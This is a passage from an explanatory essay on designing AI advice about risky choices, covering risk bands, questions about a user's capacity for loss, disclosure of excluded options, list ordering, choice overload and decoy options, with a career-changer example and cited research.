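Objectives widen the search but don't guarantee a list with both safe and bold options. An AI could also be required to look for at least one feasible option in each risk band. This would vary the risks more directly than verbalized sampling, which asks for unusual answers.

With the bands from the audit example, a list of three with one option from each band must contain C, either A or B, and either D or E. For the five people in the table at the start of this section, the largest loss from any of these four lists is $1,500. The rule excludes A, B, C, where the largest loss is $3,500, and C, D, E, where it is $9,000. But it also excludes four other lists, such as B, D, E, that would cost nobody more than $1,500. The rule is therefore mainly useful for preventing one-sided lists, and developers shouldn't rely on it to find the best list.

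As in an audit, the bands have to reflect the user's circumstances. Generating each band's options in a separate request would also make sense, since earlier items in a list can influence later ones. The AI then needs to check that each option is feasible before combining the options. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a rule improves the decisions people make with AI advice.

### Asking how large a loss the user could bear

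Questions about capacity for loss should be concrete. "How many months could you pay your bills without your salary?" is easier to answer accurately than "Are you comfortable with risk?", and the AI can check the answer against other facts.

The answer can help make an option workable as well as rule options out. Suppose the career changer is considering a ten-month course, and a grant would cover the fees. Without the second salary, the household would be $1,500 short each month. Its $12,000 in savings would last eight months, leaving the plan $3,000 short. An AI that used capacity only to rule options out would drop the course. A better response would list it with ways to close the gap, such as saving for a few more months first or working during a break.

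For this reason, an AI should probably generate options before it considers how much the person can afford to lose. If it starts from the fact that money is tight, it may never include the course. A large capacity for loss also doesn't justify a bold recommendation. The SEC's staff say that a client's ability to withstand heavy losses does not by itself put a risky product in their best interest.

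### Saying what is missing

An AI can tell the user which options it excluded and why. For example, it could say, "I left out plans that involve borrowing against your home, because you said your income is uncertain." The user can then dispute an omission they might not have noticed, by replying that their income is about to become secure or that they would still like to see those plans. EU firms must similarly tell clients when they have considered only a restricted range of options.

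An AI can't report options it never generated, though. Its stated reasons may also be wrong, so the explanation could make an incomplete list look complete. Describing the limits of its search would also help. If the AI says "I haven't checked for training grants in your region," the career changer knows where to look next, even if the AI knows of no such grant.

A vague line such as "there may be other options" is unlikely to be enough. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how likely each one was. When the researchers removed whole branches, people should have added the probability of the missing causes to the category for all other problems. Everyone, including experienced mechanics, added far too little. The experiment was about causes rather than actions, but it suggests that people underestimate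 what a list leaves out unless someone names it.

### Varying the order

If people or AI agents favour options near the top of a list, a fixed order gives the same option an advantage every time. Shuffling the list spreads that advantage evenly across many users, but each user still sees one order and may still favour whatever comes first.

Shuffling can do more for an AI agent than for a person, because the agent can rank the same plans several times in different orders and compare the results. If the top-ranked plan changes with the order, the agent has a reason to look more closely or ask the user. People won't read a list several times, but sorting the options by risk makes it easier for them to spot a lopsided list. Sorting also shows them which option is in the middle. It is an open question whether sorting or shuffling leads to better decisions about risk.

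### The costs of a wider list

Long lists don't always overwhelm people. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, though results varied widely between studies. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) found that more options cause problems when, for example, the options are complicated or people are unsure what they want. Both conditions are common when someone asks an AI about a career or a medical treatment. An AI could keep its first answer short by giving one option from each band and offering to expand any of them.

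Requiring the AI to fill every band can also produce unworkable options. If someone with large debts has no feasible bold option, the AI may invent one or suggest a loan that no bank would grant. The rule should therefore allow an empty band but require the AI to say that it looked there and found nothing workable, because the user might know of an option that fits.

An extreme option added for balance can change what people choose even if nobody takes it. Suppose a list contains A, C and E, with standard deviations of $0, $10,000 and $20,000, and the user wants an option that seems halfway between safe and risky. If perceived risk depends equally on an option's rank in the list and its position within the range, C scores 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the user takes it. The AI then adds an option with a standard deviation of $40,000. The perceived risk of C falls to 0.29 and that of E to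 0.58, so the user takes E, which has twice the standard deviation of C.

An AI should therefore list an option only if it would be the best choice for some plausible user. If the new option has a mean gain of $12,000, it fails this test, because E offers $13,000 with half the standard deviation, and nobody who is risk-neutral or risk-averse should prefer the new one. For the career changer, "Resign today with no savings" also fails if resigning after six months of saving leads to the same job. Full-time training passes, because it could be the best option on the list for someone with enough savings and a good chance of finding work afterwards.
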